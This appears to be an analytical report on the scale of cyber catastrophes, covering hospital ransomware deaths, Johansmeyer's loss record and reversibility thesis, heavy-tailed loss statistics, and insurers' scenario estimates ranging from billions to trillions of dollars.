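There is better evidence for a death in London. In June 2024 a ransomware attack hit Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors, and the two worst-affected trusts cancelled more than 10,000 appointments. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) reports that King's College Hospital's trust investigated one patient's unexpected death and found several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result" caused by the attack. The trust did not say that the patient would have lived if the result had come on time. The BBC also cites a Health Service Journal count of 170 cases in which the attack harmed patients, of which one was severe, 14 were moderate and the rest were minor.

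#### Emergency calls in Australia

Outages can also kill people who never reach a hospital. On 18 September 2025 a firewall upgrade at Optus, an Australian telephone company, stopped many customers from calling Triple Zero, the national emergency number. The failure lasted over 13 hours, partly because ordinary calls still worked and Optus did not notice the problem.

Reports differ on how many deaths were linked to the 2025 Optus outage. iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court* links it to four deaths, while Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) links it to two and says that more than 450 calls failed. A Senate inquiry referred to "several", according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands* (2026). Part of the difference may come from a baby's death that early reports included. Police later said the outage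 was unlikely to have contributed to that death, because a relative had quickly got through on another phone. None of these reports cites a coroner's finding that anyone would have survived if the first call had connected.

Another Australian company, Telstra, had a large outage in July 2026, which it blamed on a faulty server that keeps the network's clocks in step. Telstra denied that the outage had contributed to a death in South Australia, saying it had no active outage in the area, according to SBS News' *Telstra says no 'active outage' in area where person died* (2026). A phone company can rule out a link by showing that its network was working there, if its records are right. When a call did fail, someone still has to work out whether an ambulance would have arrived in time had the call gone through.

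### A nationwide hospital outage

The American estimates give a rough idea of what would happen if every general hospital in the United States lost its computers for four weeks. Let *N* be the number of patients in hospital when the outage begins, *A* the number admitted each week and *w* the number of weeks. If *e*₀ and *e*₁ are the increases in the risk of death for the two groups, the number of extra deaths is

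*N* *e*₀ + *w* *A* *e*₁.

*Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* counts 4,531 general hospitals. Non-attacked hospitals in Neprash and colleagues' comparison states averaged about 2,275 Medicare admissions a year. If that average holds nationwide, there are about 200,000 Medicare admissions a week, and with an average stay of five days, about 140,000 Medicare patients are in hospital at any time. For patients admitted in the first week of an attack, McGlave and colleagues estimated an increase of 0.43 to 0.54 points. They warn that this figure is harder to interpret because attacked hospitals may have changed which patients they accepted.

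| Medicare patients | Number | Increase in risk | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital when the outage begins | 140,000 | 1.27 to 1.40 points | about 1,800 to 2,000 |
| Admitted during the next four weeks | 800,000 | 0.43 to 0.54 points | about 3,400 to 4,300 |

The total is about 5,200 to 6,300 deaths, counting only patients in traditional Medicare. Other patients are more numerous but mostly younger. If they had as many extra deaths, the total would be about 10,000 to 13,000.

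The uncertainty is much larger than these ranges. The confidence interval for the first group alone runs from about 600 to 3,000 deaths. If most of the extra hospital deaths were among people who would have died within a month anyway, the lasting effect on the number of deaths could be small.

It could also be much worse. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients whom the attacked hospitals lost, which would be impossible in a nationwide outage. Each hospital would have to treat its full number of patients without computers, 20% to 32% more than the attacked hospitals treated in their first week (1 / 0.83 and 1 / 0.76). Ghafur and colleagues noted that nobody understood what would happen if an attack on the NHS were too large for other hospitals to take in the patients.

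Paper records and handwritten orders would help, if staff know how to use them. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* (2026) describes a survey of 284 people who buy cybersecurity for European hospitals. Of these, 59% were confident that their hospital could run safely for 24 hours without its main patient records, but only 14% were confident about 72 hours. Only a quarter had held a full rehearsal in the past year. The survey measures confidence, not patient outcomes, and staff might get better at manual work after the first few days. A government could also free staff for emergencies by postponing planned operations nationwide.

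Ireland has come closest to testing a nationwide loss of hospital computers. In May 2021, ransomware led its public health service to shut down its computers across the country, and full restoration took about four months. Hospitals stayed open and treated emergencies, so such a loss does not stop all care. However, this was not a full test, because some systems came back much sooner than others and private hospitals could take some urgent patients.

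Restoring the computers sooner would prevent only the later deaths. In the calculation above, ending the outage after one week instead of four would save about 2,600 to 3,200 Medicare patients. It would save few of the 1,800 to 2,000 in the first group, because most of them would have died or gone home by then.

A typical attack on one hospital is far below even California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. All the American attacks from 2016 to 2021 together probably killed only slightly more than 50 Medicare patients. A four-week nationwide outage, with 10,000 to 13,000 deaths, would far exceed California's threshold and also meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands. It would have to kill roughly 800 to 1,000 times as many people to reach Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million deaths.

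## The loss record and the argument that cyber damage is reversible

Insurers have tracked the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes for decades, but until recently nobody kept a comparable list for digital incidents. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral student at the University of Kent, has compiled one from published estimates. He concludes that societies can easily absorb digital catastrophes, mainly because people can undo the damage quickly.

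### Johansmeyer's list of losses

In *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (2024), Johansmeyer counted 21 cyber events since 1998 that had many victims and cost at least $800 million each in 2023 dollars. He says that using this threshold instead of $1 billion added two events to a very short list. The 21 events cost $310.4 billion in total. About 60% of this came from 2003 and 2004, and most of that from SoBig and MyDoom, two malicious programs that spread by email.

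According to Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion between 1998 and 2021, nearly 14 times as much as the recorded digital incidents. Swiss Re's total includes many disasters that cost less than $800 million, which explains part of the gap. But smaller digital incidents would have to add trillions of dollars to close it.

Johansmeyer later added four events from 2023 and 2024. Three were attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer program; Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments; and CDK, which makes software for car dealers. The fourth was the CrowdStrike outage. Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* puts their combined cost at $5.7 billion but also gives a range of $8 billion to $10 billion.

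His latest list, in *Rewriting History* (2026), has 24 events with total losses of about $356 billion in 2025 dollars. The average loss is $14.8 billion, but the median is about $5 billion, because the two largest events account for two-fifths of the total.

### The reversibility thesis

Johansmeyer (2023), in *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare*, explains the modest losses by the reversibility thesis. The cost of a disaster depends on how many victims it has and how long each is out of action. If *N* victims each lose *c* dollars a day for *t* days and spend *r* on repairs, the total is

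*N* × (*c* × *t* + *r*).

Malware can make *N* very large because it crosses borders easily. But victims can usually reinstall their software or restore a backup without replacing equipment, which keeps *t* and *r* small. After a hurricane, crews have to bring new parts to every broken pole, often along blocked roads. A regional storm can therefore cost more than a global malware attack. WannaCry reached about 150 countries and cost $4 billion, while Hurricane Ian mostly hit Florida and the Carolinas and cost about $100 billion. Johansmeyer thinks fast recovery has capped the cost of digital attacks.

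His main example compares two power cuts. On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to about 230,000 people. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and everyone had power again within six hours. In August 2021, Hurricane Ida destroyed more than 22,000 poles, 26,000 spans of wire and 5,261 transformers, and 1.1 million people in Louisiana had no electricity for more than a week. Ida caused at least 130 times as many person-hours without power (1.1 million × 168 hours against 230,000 × 6).

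The six hours cover only the time it took to restore electricity. The attackers had also erased computers and overwritten the firmware of devices that let the control rooms operate the substations. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in March 2016 that the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later. Ukrainians had electricity in the meantime because staff could run the grid by hand. A company without manual controls, or without enough people to use them, might have been unable to restore power until its computers were working again.

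Attackers can also try to slow repairs. In April 2022, Russian hackers tried to cut off power to about 2 million Ukrainians with malware that would also have hindered restoration. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, accepts that this was aimed at reversibility, but doubts that the outage would have lasted a week, because digital damage tends to occur in fewer places. Russian missiles left 4.5 million Ukrainians without power that November, which is a fairer comparison for the malware attack than Hurricane Ida because the attacker, the country and the year were the same. But the malware failed because the defenders caught it in time, so nobody found out how quickly they could have reversed the damage.

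Digital damage can also be in more places than physical damage. Hurricane Ida broke about 53,000 poles, spans and transformers, while CrowdStrike's update crashed 8.5 million machines. Those machines needed no new parts, but many would have if an attacker had destroyed their firmware.

The argument that cyber damage is reversible fits most of the attacks on Johansmeyer's list, but it depends on conditions that an attacker can sometimes remove, such as intact backups, spare devices and a way to work by hand. It also covers only restoration, not irreversible losses.

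### Lewis's claim that no catastrophe has happened

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020) that "there has never been a catastrophic cyberattack." For Lewis, a catastrophe has to cause casualties and destruction on a large scale, so none of the events on Johansmeyer's list would count.

This definition almost guarantees that purely digital harm will not count as a catastrophe. An attack on payment systems that cost $10 trillion but caused no physical damage would not qualify under Lewis's standard, although it would meet the highest financial threshold anyone in this debate has proposed.

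Lewis expects no catastrophe, partly because he thinks only a few states have the skill to cause one, and those states fear massive retaliation. Skilled criminals, in his view, would earn almost nothing from mass destruction. He also argues that modern economies are hard to damage because they have so many separate targets and people quickly repair what breaks. He cites the Second World War, when people kept working and rebuilt despite bombing that planners had expected to destroy civilian morale and production.

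Lewis also wrote that no one had ever died from a cyberattack. This was probably already wrong in 2020, because Neprash and colleagues later estimated that ransomware attacks on hospitals from 2016 onwards killed patients. He also wrongly said that no one died in the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated in 2012 that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

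Control Global's *A critical look at the CSIS Report “Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe”* (2020) objects that attacks in peacetime are a poor guide to what states would do in a war. This is a good objection to Lewis's argument about retaliation, because a state already under attack has less to lose. Lewis partly agrees, since he expected that Iran might use cyberattacks to cause major damage once it had decided to fight a major war with the United States.

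### Problems with the loss figures

The early estimates are very rough. For SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, which make up 57% of the total, Johansmeyer relied mainly on mi2g, a security firm that published figures without explaining how it calculated them. Other experts accused mi2g of spreading fear. Many of the remaining estimates come from corporate blogs and lists of "worst viruses" that may all repeat one lost source. For one 1998 event, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion", and Johansmeyer picked $1 billion, which he calls "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

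Johansmeyer replies that exaggerated estimates would strengthen his case, because the true losses would be even smaller compared with those from natural disasters. This is a good answer for the total but not for the trend, because he tended to choose high estimates for old events and low ones for recent events.

| Event | Published estimates | Johansmeyer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | $7.7 billion to $15 billion | $15 billion |
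| Klez, 2001 | $9 billion to $19.8 billion | $18.9 billion |
| SoBig, 2003 | $30 billion to $37.1 billion | $37 billion |
| MyDoom, 2004 | $4 billion to $38.5 billion | $38 billion |
| MOVEit, 2023 | $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion | $1 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $1 billion to $5.4 billion | $1.7 billion |

He has good reasons for some of these choices. The published figures for MOVEit assume that every stolen record costs $165, which would mean that one small reinsurer lost nearly 80% of its annual premiums without anyone noticing. Insurers told him privately that the whole event had cost less than $1 billion. His figure for Change Healthcare is harder to defend. It is the parent company UnitedHealth's early forecast of its own costs, which later rose to about $3.1 billion, and it leaves out the losses of hospitals and pharmacies that could not get paid. Even with higher figures for all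 four recent events, losses in 2023 and 2024 would be far below those of 2003 and 2004.

#### Attacks on a single company

Johansmeyer leaves out attacks on a single company, such as the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax, which cost about $1.4 billion. He explains in *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026) that such attacks do not necessarily have the wide secondary effects of an event with many direct victims. But the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover affected more than 5,000 organisations and cost £1.9 billion, according to estimates by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates cyber incidents. That cost is higher than Johansmeyer's figure for any of the four recent events. Adding attacks on single companies would raise the total by only a few billion dollars, but it would make the years since 2017 look less quiet.

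#### Growing dependence on computers

Johansmeyer adjusts old losses for inflation but not for economic growth or people's increased dependence on computers. SoBig caused $37 billion in losses, about 0.3% of American output in 2003. The same share today would be nearly $100 billion, compared with the $73 billion he gets by adjusting for inflation alone.

Johansmeyer (2025) told the national security website War on the Rocks, in *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective*, that losses should grow as more economic activity depends on computers, but he still thinks reversibility limits how large a single event can become. The evidence since 2004 supports him so far, because dependence on computers has grown enormously and no event has caused losses close to SoBig's.

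Why losses fell is less clear. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer attributes much of the fall to better security, but his 2026 slides list it as a question for future research. If better security is the reason, losses will stay low only as long as defenders keep up with attackers. Reversibility would be a more durable limit, but it can't easily explain the fall, since people could already reinstall software in 2003.

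#### What the attackers wanted

Few of the attackers on Johansmeyer's list were trying to do as much damage as they could, so the list has the same weakness as the case histories of destructive malware. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* attributes only $40 billion of the losses to states, which have the most skill and money. Much less capable people, such as the student in Manila who wrote ILOVEYOU, caused some of the largest losses.

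Johansmeyer replies to people who say past attacks could have been much worse that the attacks could also have been much milder, and he likens those who keep predicting a disaster that never comes to doomsday forecasters. He is right that luck works both ways, but bad luck can add more to losses than good luck can remove. A $10 billion attack could have cost at most $10 billion less, but it could have cost $100 billion more.

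### Heavy tails

How well past losses indicate the worst case depends on how quickly losses become rarer as their size increases. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, rare extreme events account for much of the total loss, so past averages are a poor guide to the worst case.

Suppose there are two kinds of disaster, each of which costs $15 billion on average. For the thin-tailed kind, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* billion dollars is e^(−*x*/15). For the heavy-tailed kind, every loss is at least $5 billion, and the chance that it exceeds *x* billion is (5/*x*)^1.5. As disasters accumulate, the largest expected loss grows much faster for the heavy-tailed kind.

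| Number of disasters | Expected largest loss, thin tail | Expected largest loss, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $44 billion | $63 billion |
| 100 | $78 billion | $289 billion |
| 1,000 | $112 billion | $1,340 billion |

Ten times as many disasters would add about $35 billion to the expected maximum loss if the tail is thin, but would more than quadruple it if the tail is heavy. It would be very hard to tell the two kinds of tail apart after only ten disasters, and Johansmeyer's list has only 24.

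The exponent in the heavy-tailed formula, here 1.5, is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. If the index is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and if it is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. With an infinite mean, the average loss never settles, because sooner or later an event is so large that it outweighs all the earlier ones. Real losses cannot be infinite, since the world has a limited amount of wealth, so any such formula must stop working above some size, but that size cannot be worked out from the formula itself.

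#### Is the average loss finite?

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two studies, by Eling and Wirfs and by Eling and Schnell, that put the tail index of cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also reports values below 1, for losses between 2008 and 2020, and warns that insurers may be unable to cover such a risk. By contrast, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), which analyses complaints to the French gendarmerie, finds a finite mean but an infinite variance.

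Part of the disagreement probably comes from the data, since people who report a crime to the local police have usually lost much less than a multinational company can. The method matters too. A common way to estimate the index is to choose a threshold *u*, take the *k* losses above it, and calculate

*k* / Σ ln(*x*ᵢ / *u*),

where *x*ᵢ is the size of each loss. Applied to Johansmeyer's 24 losses with a threshold of $800 million, this gives an index of about 0.5, which would mean an infinite mean. With a threshold of $15 billion, only nine losses remain and the index is about 1.5, which would mean a finite one. Nine losses are so few that the margin of error runs from roughly 0.5 to 2.6. The same list can therefore support either side.

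*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studies small cyber events because large ones are scarce. The researchers had an AI model sort cyber-insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with at least two victims. They measured each event by its number of victims because insurance payments do not show the full loss. The results fit a tail index of 0.74, which would make events with ten times as many victims about 5.5 times rarer.

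To estimate costs from victim counts, Henderson and colleagues assumed that an event with 100 times as many victims as MOVEit would cost 100 times as much, or about $200 billion. They expect one such event every 206 years on average. This figure is extremely uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years, and a few very long estimates seem to have pulled up the average. The interval would be about 130 years if we started from their figure of one MOVEit-sized event every 4.2 years and assumed that events become 5.5 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size.

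Their model also fits the older losses badly. It predicts an event of about $20 billion every 28 years, but Johansmeyer's list has five that large since 1998, all before 2005. Henderson and colleagues accept that the early years were much worse and think the model fits the later ones. The expected wait for a $200 billion event therefore depends heavily on whether large losses will again become as frequent as they were in the early 2000s.

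If reversibility limits losses, the very largest events should be rarer than a pure heavy-tailed formula predicts. Henderson and colleagues tested two alternative formulas in which the probability of an event falls faster as its size grows. Both fit slightly better, but the difference was too small to mean much. They also counted victims, whereas reversibility mainly limits the cost per victim. They suggest that this cost could fall in a very large event because people react and protect themselves, but it could also rise if thousands of victims needed the same engineers at once.

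### What 27 years without a $100 billion event can rule out

No event on Johansmeyer's list cost $100 billion. If such events happen at random an average of *λ* times a year, the chance of seeing none in 27 years is e^(−27*λ*), which falls to 5% when *λ* is about 0.11, or one event every nine years. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only rates higher than that, and only if the risk has stayed the same since 1998. It is much better evidence about ordinary large incidents, half of which cost less than about $5 billion.

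Johansmeyer also rejects Lloyd's scenario of a $3.5 trillion attack because it would cost more than ten times as much as all the past events in the record combined. That is a strong argument only if the distribution of losses has a thin tail, because with a heavy tail a new event can be many times larger than any before it. The scenario would then have to be judged by whether each of its steps could happen.

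## Scenario models of an extreme event

No digital attack has yet cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so estimates of the damage come from simulation. A modeller imagines an attack, assumes how far it spreads and how people respond, and calculates the loss. Egan, Cartagena and colleagues explain in *Cyber operational risk scenarios for insurance companies* (2019) that insurers use such scenarios because they have little historical experience to base their assumptions on. Scenario estimates range from about $500 million to $16 trillion, and much of the difference comes from assumptions about recovery.

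### From an imagined attack to a loss

CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019) explains its method in unusual detail. CyRiM is a research project in Singapore whose partners include several insurers. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies built the scenario. In it, a crime organisation hires six programmers to write a ransomware worm. The worm arrives in an email about a year-end bonus, encrypts computers across the victim's network and forwards the email to everyone in the victim's address book. Within 24 hours it encrypts nearly 30 million devices.

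To estimate the cost, the modellers started with the share of companies infected. In the mildest version, they set this at 1% to 9%, depending on the company's size and industry, based on past malware. They then estimated how many computers would fail inside each company and how much of its revenue depended on them. They multiplied the lost daily revenue by the length of the outage, capped at 30 days, to get most of the direct loss. The rest was ransoms and the cost of cleaning up the machines.

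They calculated the indirect loss from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. The tables let them work out how much revenue other companies would lose for each dollar the infected companies lost. The last column below is their total divided by the number of infected companies.

| Version | Companies infected | Direct loss | Indirect loss | Total loss | Loss per infected company |
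|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operating system vulnerable | 250,000 | $59 billion | $26 billion | $85 billion | $340,000 |
| Two operating systems vulnerable | 501,000 | $110 billion | $49 billion | $159 billion | $317,000 |
| Two vulnerable, backups deleted | 613,000 | $133 billion | $60 billion | $193 billion | $315,000 |

In the worst version of the scenario, the ransomware also deletes the victims' backups, but the estimated loss per infected company is no higher than when the backups survive. The model adds insurance claims for the lost data but seems to leave the length of the outage unchanged. The $193 billion is therefore an estimate for a wider attack and is almost no guide to what happens when companies cannot restore their data.

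The indirect loss is also about 45% of the direct loss in every version. In reality the ratio should rise as more companies fail, because their customers have fewer alternative suppliers. The NotPetya study estimated that customers lost four times as much as the victims, although that estimate has serious problems.

CyRiM's total could be too high or too low. It counted lost revenue, which overstates the harm to a shop that still has its unsold stock and may sell it later. But it left out public bodies and companies with fewer than 20 employees. It also assumed that a company could replace all its computers within several days, even with many other victims doing the same. At two hours per device, replacing 30 million devices would take 750,000 people ten days.

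### Three estimates of a cloud failure

*Counting the cost* (Maynard, 2017) describes a scenario that Lloyd's developed with the modelling company Cyence. Environmental activists tamper with a hypervisor, the program that lets one physical machine run many customers' virtual servers. The servers crash whenever anyone restarts them. Engineers take 24 hours to find the malicious code and another 24 to write a patch. Restarting the service takes at least six hours, and customers need at least one more to get their own systems running. The best-prepared customers are therefore down for 55 hours, and the worst-prepared for nearly six days.

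Cyence estimated that an outage of 12 to 18 hours would cost companies in the United States, Canada and Europe $4.6 billion on average, which is close to Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. For an outage of two and a half to three days, the average was $53 billion, with a 95% range of $15.6 billion to $121.4 billion. These figures cover only lost income and extra expenses, not lost customers or harm to people.

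Companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue made up 0.3% of the businesses in the model but suffered 84% of the loss in the longer outage. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many of these companies could switch to a second provider, which is one reason the range is wide.

In a later study with another modelling company, AIR Worldwide, Lloyd's estimated that the failure of a top cloud provider could cost the American economy $15 billion. A third model gives only $0.54 billion to $1.26 billion for the United States. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* attributes this low figure to a relatively quick recovery. Geography cannot explain the gap, since both of these estimates are for the United States.

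#### How a sector model works

Martin Eling, Mauro Elvedi and Greg Falco developed the third model, which applies one method to six attacks so that readers can compare them. The American Academy of Actuaries published Eling's article about the model in its magazine but did not develop the model.

The model tracks each sector's inoperability, the share of its normal output that it cannot produce. In the standard version of the method, inoperability changes from one day to the next according to

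*q*(*t* + 1) = *q*(*t*) + *k* [*A* *q*(*t*) + *c*(*t*) − *q*(*t*)].

Here *q* lists the inoperability of every sector, *A* describes how strongly inoperability in one sector affects another, *c* is the continuing direct disruption, and *k* is the speed of adjustment. Suppose telecommunications loses 40% of its capacity and stays at that level, and retail's dependence on it is 0.1. Retail then moves towards a loss of 4% (0.1 × 40%). If *k* is 0.2, retail's loss is 0.8% of its output after one day and 1.4% after two.

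Once the attack ends, each sector's inoperability shrinks. If a sector starts with a fraction *q*₀ out of action and the gap halves every *h* days, it loses in total about

1.44 × *q*₀ × *h*

days of its normal output. A sector that loses 40% of its capacity and halves the gap every five days loses 2.9 days of output. If halving the gap takes 50 days, it loses 29.

In Eling's model, an attack on American hospitals costs between $6.2 billion and $62.1 billion, depending on how much of their work stops and how quickly it recovers. A coordinated attack on several sectors, including energy, manufacturing and finance, costs between $24.2 billion and $47.1 billion. An attack on hospitals alone can therefore cost more than the multi-sector attack if the hospitals recover slowly enough.

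*The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risk Scenarios* (Eling, Elvedi and Falco, 2023) gives a lower range for the six attacks, from $0.7 billion to $35 billion, though its abstract may leave out the more pessimistic assumptions. Even $62.1 billion is about 0.3% of American GDP, and Eling concludes that insurers, which have handled disasters of that size before, could cover such losses.

### Estimates in the trillions

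The largest estimates come from models of the whole economy. They compare five years of output after an attack with what the economy would otherwise have produced, so they can include recessions and lost confidence.

Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues (2014), in *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario*, imagine an employee sabotaging the main product of Sybil, a fictional database company with about half the world market. The sabotage reaches customers in a routine upgrade and puts small errors into their data and backups for 15 months before anyone discovers it. People then stop trusting computers, and the world economy shrinks for six months. The loss over five years is $4.5 trillion, or 8% of one year's world output.

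Ruffle and colleagues put the loss at $15 trillion in the most extreme version and $8.8 trillion in the next most severe. The only difference in the assumptions they list is that the errors go unnoticed for 24 months in the most extreme version and 15 months in the other, so nine more months of undetected corruption add $6.2 trillion. This result depends on the assumption that the corruption also reaches the backups.

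Lloyd's (2023) worked with the same Cambridge centre to model an attack on a major payments system in *Lloyd's systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn*. The $3.5 trillion loss is the probability-weighted average of three versions of the scenario, with losses over five years ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The shock comes in the first year, and Lloyd's expects a full recovery by the third.

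Lloyd's gives the three versions probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12% "in the next five years", but also calls them one-in-30-year, one-in-200-year and one-in-1,000-year events. These descriptions conflict, because a one-in-30-year event has about a 3.3% chance of happening in one year, not five. If the percentages are annual, the chance that at least one version happens within five years is about 18%. If they already cover five years, it is just under 4%. Lloyd's multiplies each loss by its probability to get an "expected" loss of $140 billion, so that figure could also be for either one year or five.

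| Scenario | Estimated loss | What the estimate covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud failure | $4.6 billion to $53 billion on average | direct losses in North America and Europe | Maynard |
| Six attacks on American sectors | $0.54 billion to $62.1 billion | lost output in the United States | Eling |
| Bashe ransomware | $85 billion to $193 billion | lost revenue, repairs and ransoms worldwide | CyRiM |
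| Payments attack | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion | world output over five years | Lloyd's |
| Corrupted databases | $4.5 trillion to $15 trillion | world output over five years | Ruffle and colleagues |

Only the payments and database scenarios reach Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion threshold, and only in their most extreme versions. The same research centre worked on both, so they are not independent evidence that a digital attack could cost that much.

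### How much of the world economy would have to stop?

A simple formula gives a rough check on these totals. Let *Y* be the world's output per day, *s* the share that stops, *d* the number of days and *m* the share of the lost output that people make up later, for example by working overtime. The loss is

*Y* × *s* × *d* × (1 − *m*).

A pandemic scenario provides a convenient figure for *Y*. *Lloyd's human pandemic scenario reveals potential global economic loss of $13.6trn* (Lloyd's, 2024) puts five-year losses of $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion at 1.1% to 6.4% of global GDP. That implies world output of about $130 trillion a year, or $0.36 trillion a day.

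If an attack stops 10% of world output for ten days and people later make up half of the lost output, the loss is 0.36 × 0.1 × 10 × 0.5, or about $0.18 trillion. With the same rate of recovery, all world output would have to stop for 56 days to cause a $10 trillion loss. The next table gives the number of days needed if only part of output stops.

| Share of world output stopped | Days to lose $200 billion | Days to lose $10 trillion |
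|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 562 |
| 25% | 4.5 | 225 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 112 |

An attack could therefore meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm by stopping a tenth of the world economy for about a week and a half. The same stoppage would have to last more than a year and a half to cost $10 trillion. If people made up none of the lost output, the stoppage would need to last only half as long in each case.

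A tenth of today's world output would have to stop for about 200 days to produce the $3.5 trillion loss in the payments scenario. A payments outage of that length seems very unlikely, so the estimate must include much damage that continues after payments resume, such as bankruptcies or people's reluctance to spend and invest. The 2008 crisis is evidence that financial trouble can cause such lasting damage, but it involved real losses as well as disruption.

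#### The lockdowns of 2020

The lockdowns of 2020 are the best test of what happens when governments stop much of the world's economic activity without destroying anything. In April 2020, with schools, restaurants and most shops closed, British output was still about three-quarters of its February level. World output fell by about 3% that year instead of growing by about 3%, as forecasters had expected. That shortfall of roughly 6% equals 22 days of normal output. A loss today of $10 trillion, net of any output made up later, would equal 28 days, somewhat more than the world lost in 2020.

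Activity then returned quickly in many countries, and American output passed its pre-pandemic level in the first half of 2021. But a return to normal output does not make up for the output already lost. A restaurant that reopens in July does not serve the meals it missed in April. A car factory can make up more, because many people who delay buying a car still want one. A model that assumes all lost output has been made up once output returns to normal will badly underestimate the loss.

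Forecasters also had trouble predicting the recovery while it was happening. In October 2020 the IMF projected that the pandemic would cost $28 trillion in lost output by the end of 2025. In January 2022 it put the loss through 2024 at $13.8 trillion. The second estimate is lower mostly because the economy recovered faster than the IMF had expected, though it also covers one less year.

A digital attack could be worse than a lockdown because computers kept much of the economy going in 2020. Office staff worked from home, shops sold online and governments sent support through the banks. But people could still meet during a digital outage, and engineers might restore the most important systems within days, while the virus kept returning for years. The lockdowns are good evidence that a modern economy can survive a long interruption, but not that it can survive one in which payments and communications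 also fail.

### Adaptation and collapse

In both the formula and the Bashe model, doubling the number of failed companies or the number of days roughly doubles the loss. In practice, the loss per day changes during an outage. It falls when people find other ways to work, as the banks that read payments over the telephone did, but rises when companies run out of stocks and credit and their customers start to fail too.

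Suppose an attack stops 10% of world output on the first day. In a linear model, the share stays at 10%. If people adapt, it might shrink by a tenth each day. If the damage spreads, it might grow by a twentieth each day, reaching 41% by day 30. These rates are illustrative, and the losses below assume that people make up none of the lost output later.

| Pattern | Loss after 10 days | Loss after 30 days |
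|---|---|---|
| People adapt | $0.23 trillion | $0.34 trillion |
| Linear | $0.36 trillion | $1.07 trillion |
| Damage spreads | $0.45 trillion | $2.37 trillion |

The highest loss is about twice the lowest after ten days and about seven times the lowest after 30 days. Most recorded outages were short or confined to a few companies, so they don't help much in deciding which pattern a long, widespread outage would follow.

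Input-output tables can understate the loss because they record how much a company spends on a supplier, not how badly it needs the supplier. A shop may spend 1% of its revenue on telephone and internet service and still be unable to take card payments without it. The economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi found in 2019 that allowing for inputs that are hard to replace roughly tripled the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s. The tables can also exaggerate the loss because they normally ignore a company's ability to switch suppliers.

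#### What AI would change

The cloud, Bashe and Sybil scenarios all predate AI agents that can hack with little human help. In The Actuary Magazine's *Emerging Cyber Risks* (2024), Falco said there were not yet enough case studies for a paper on AI risk, but people should expect one soon. AI could make several of the models' assumptions too mild. The criminals in the Bashe scenario spent six months recruiting their team, and an AI agent might do much of that team's work. It might also write more convincing emails or find more ways into each network. But defenders could use AI to find the intruders or rebuild systems faster, which would shorten the outage.

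Raising the number of victims in a linear model is not enough to represent a much more capable attacker. If the mildest Bashe attack infects about 5% of the companies in the model, the model covers about 5 million companies, and infecting all of them at $340,000 each would cost $1.7 trillion. This is less than the cost of the mildest version of the attack on a single payments system, which is hard to believe. If every company with at least 20 employees lost its computers at once, hardly anyone would be left to supply replacements or process payments. The two models cannot both be close to the truth, and the Bashe model is almost certainly wrong at that scale.

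### The dispute over scenarios without precedent

Critics object that no recorded event resembles the largest scenarios. An article on the political science blog The Loop proposes 2017 as a benchmark for a realistic disaster, because two states launched destructive attacks in succession that year. The attacks cost a combined $16.7 billion, about a fifth of the damage from Hurricane Ida. The article argues that alarmist projections come from misunderstanding the risk, not from prudence. The mildest version of Lloyd's payments scenario would cost about 130 times as much as the two attacks combined.

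Even modelled cyberattacks rarely cause losses in the trillions. Eling and Schnell, in *The Impact of Extreme Cyber Events on Capital Markets*, found that most cyber scenarios involve losses of up to 2% of GDP. Researchers studying other disasters, such as world wars and financial crises, consider falls of 15% or more.

Lloyd's also has a commercial interest in the subject. More than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums go through its market, and Lloyd's used the announcement of its payments scenario to emphasise how little of the potential loss insurance covers. This interest is a reason to want more detail about the assumptions than a headline figure provides, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

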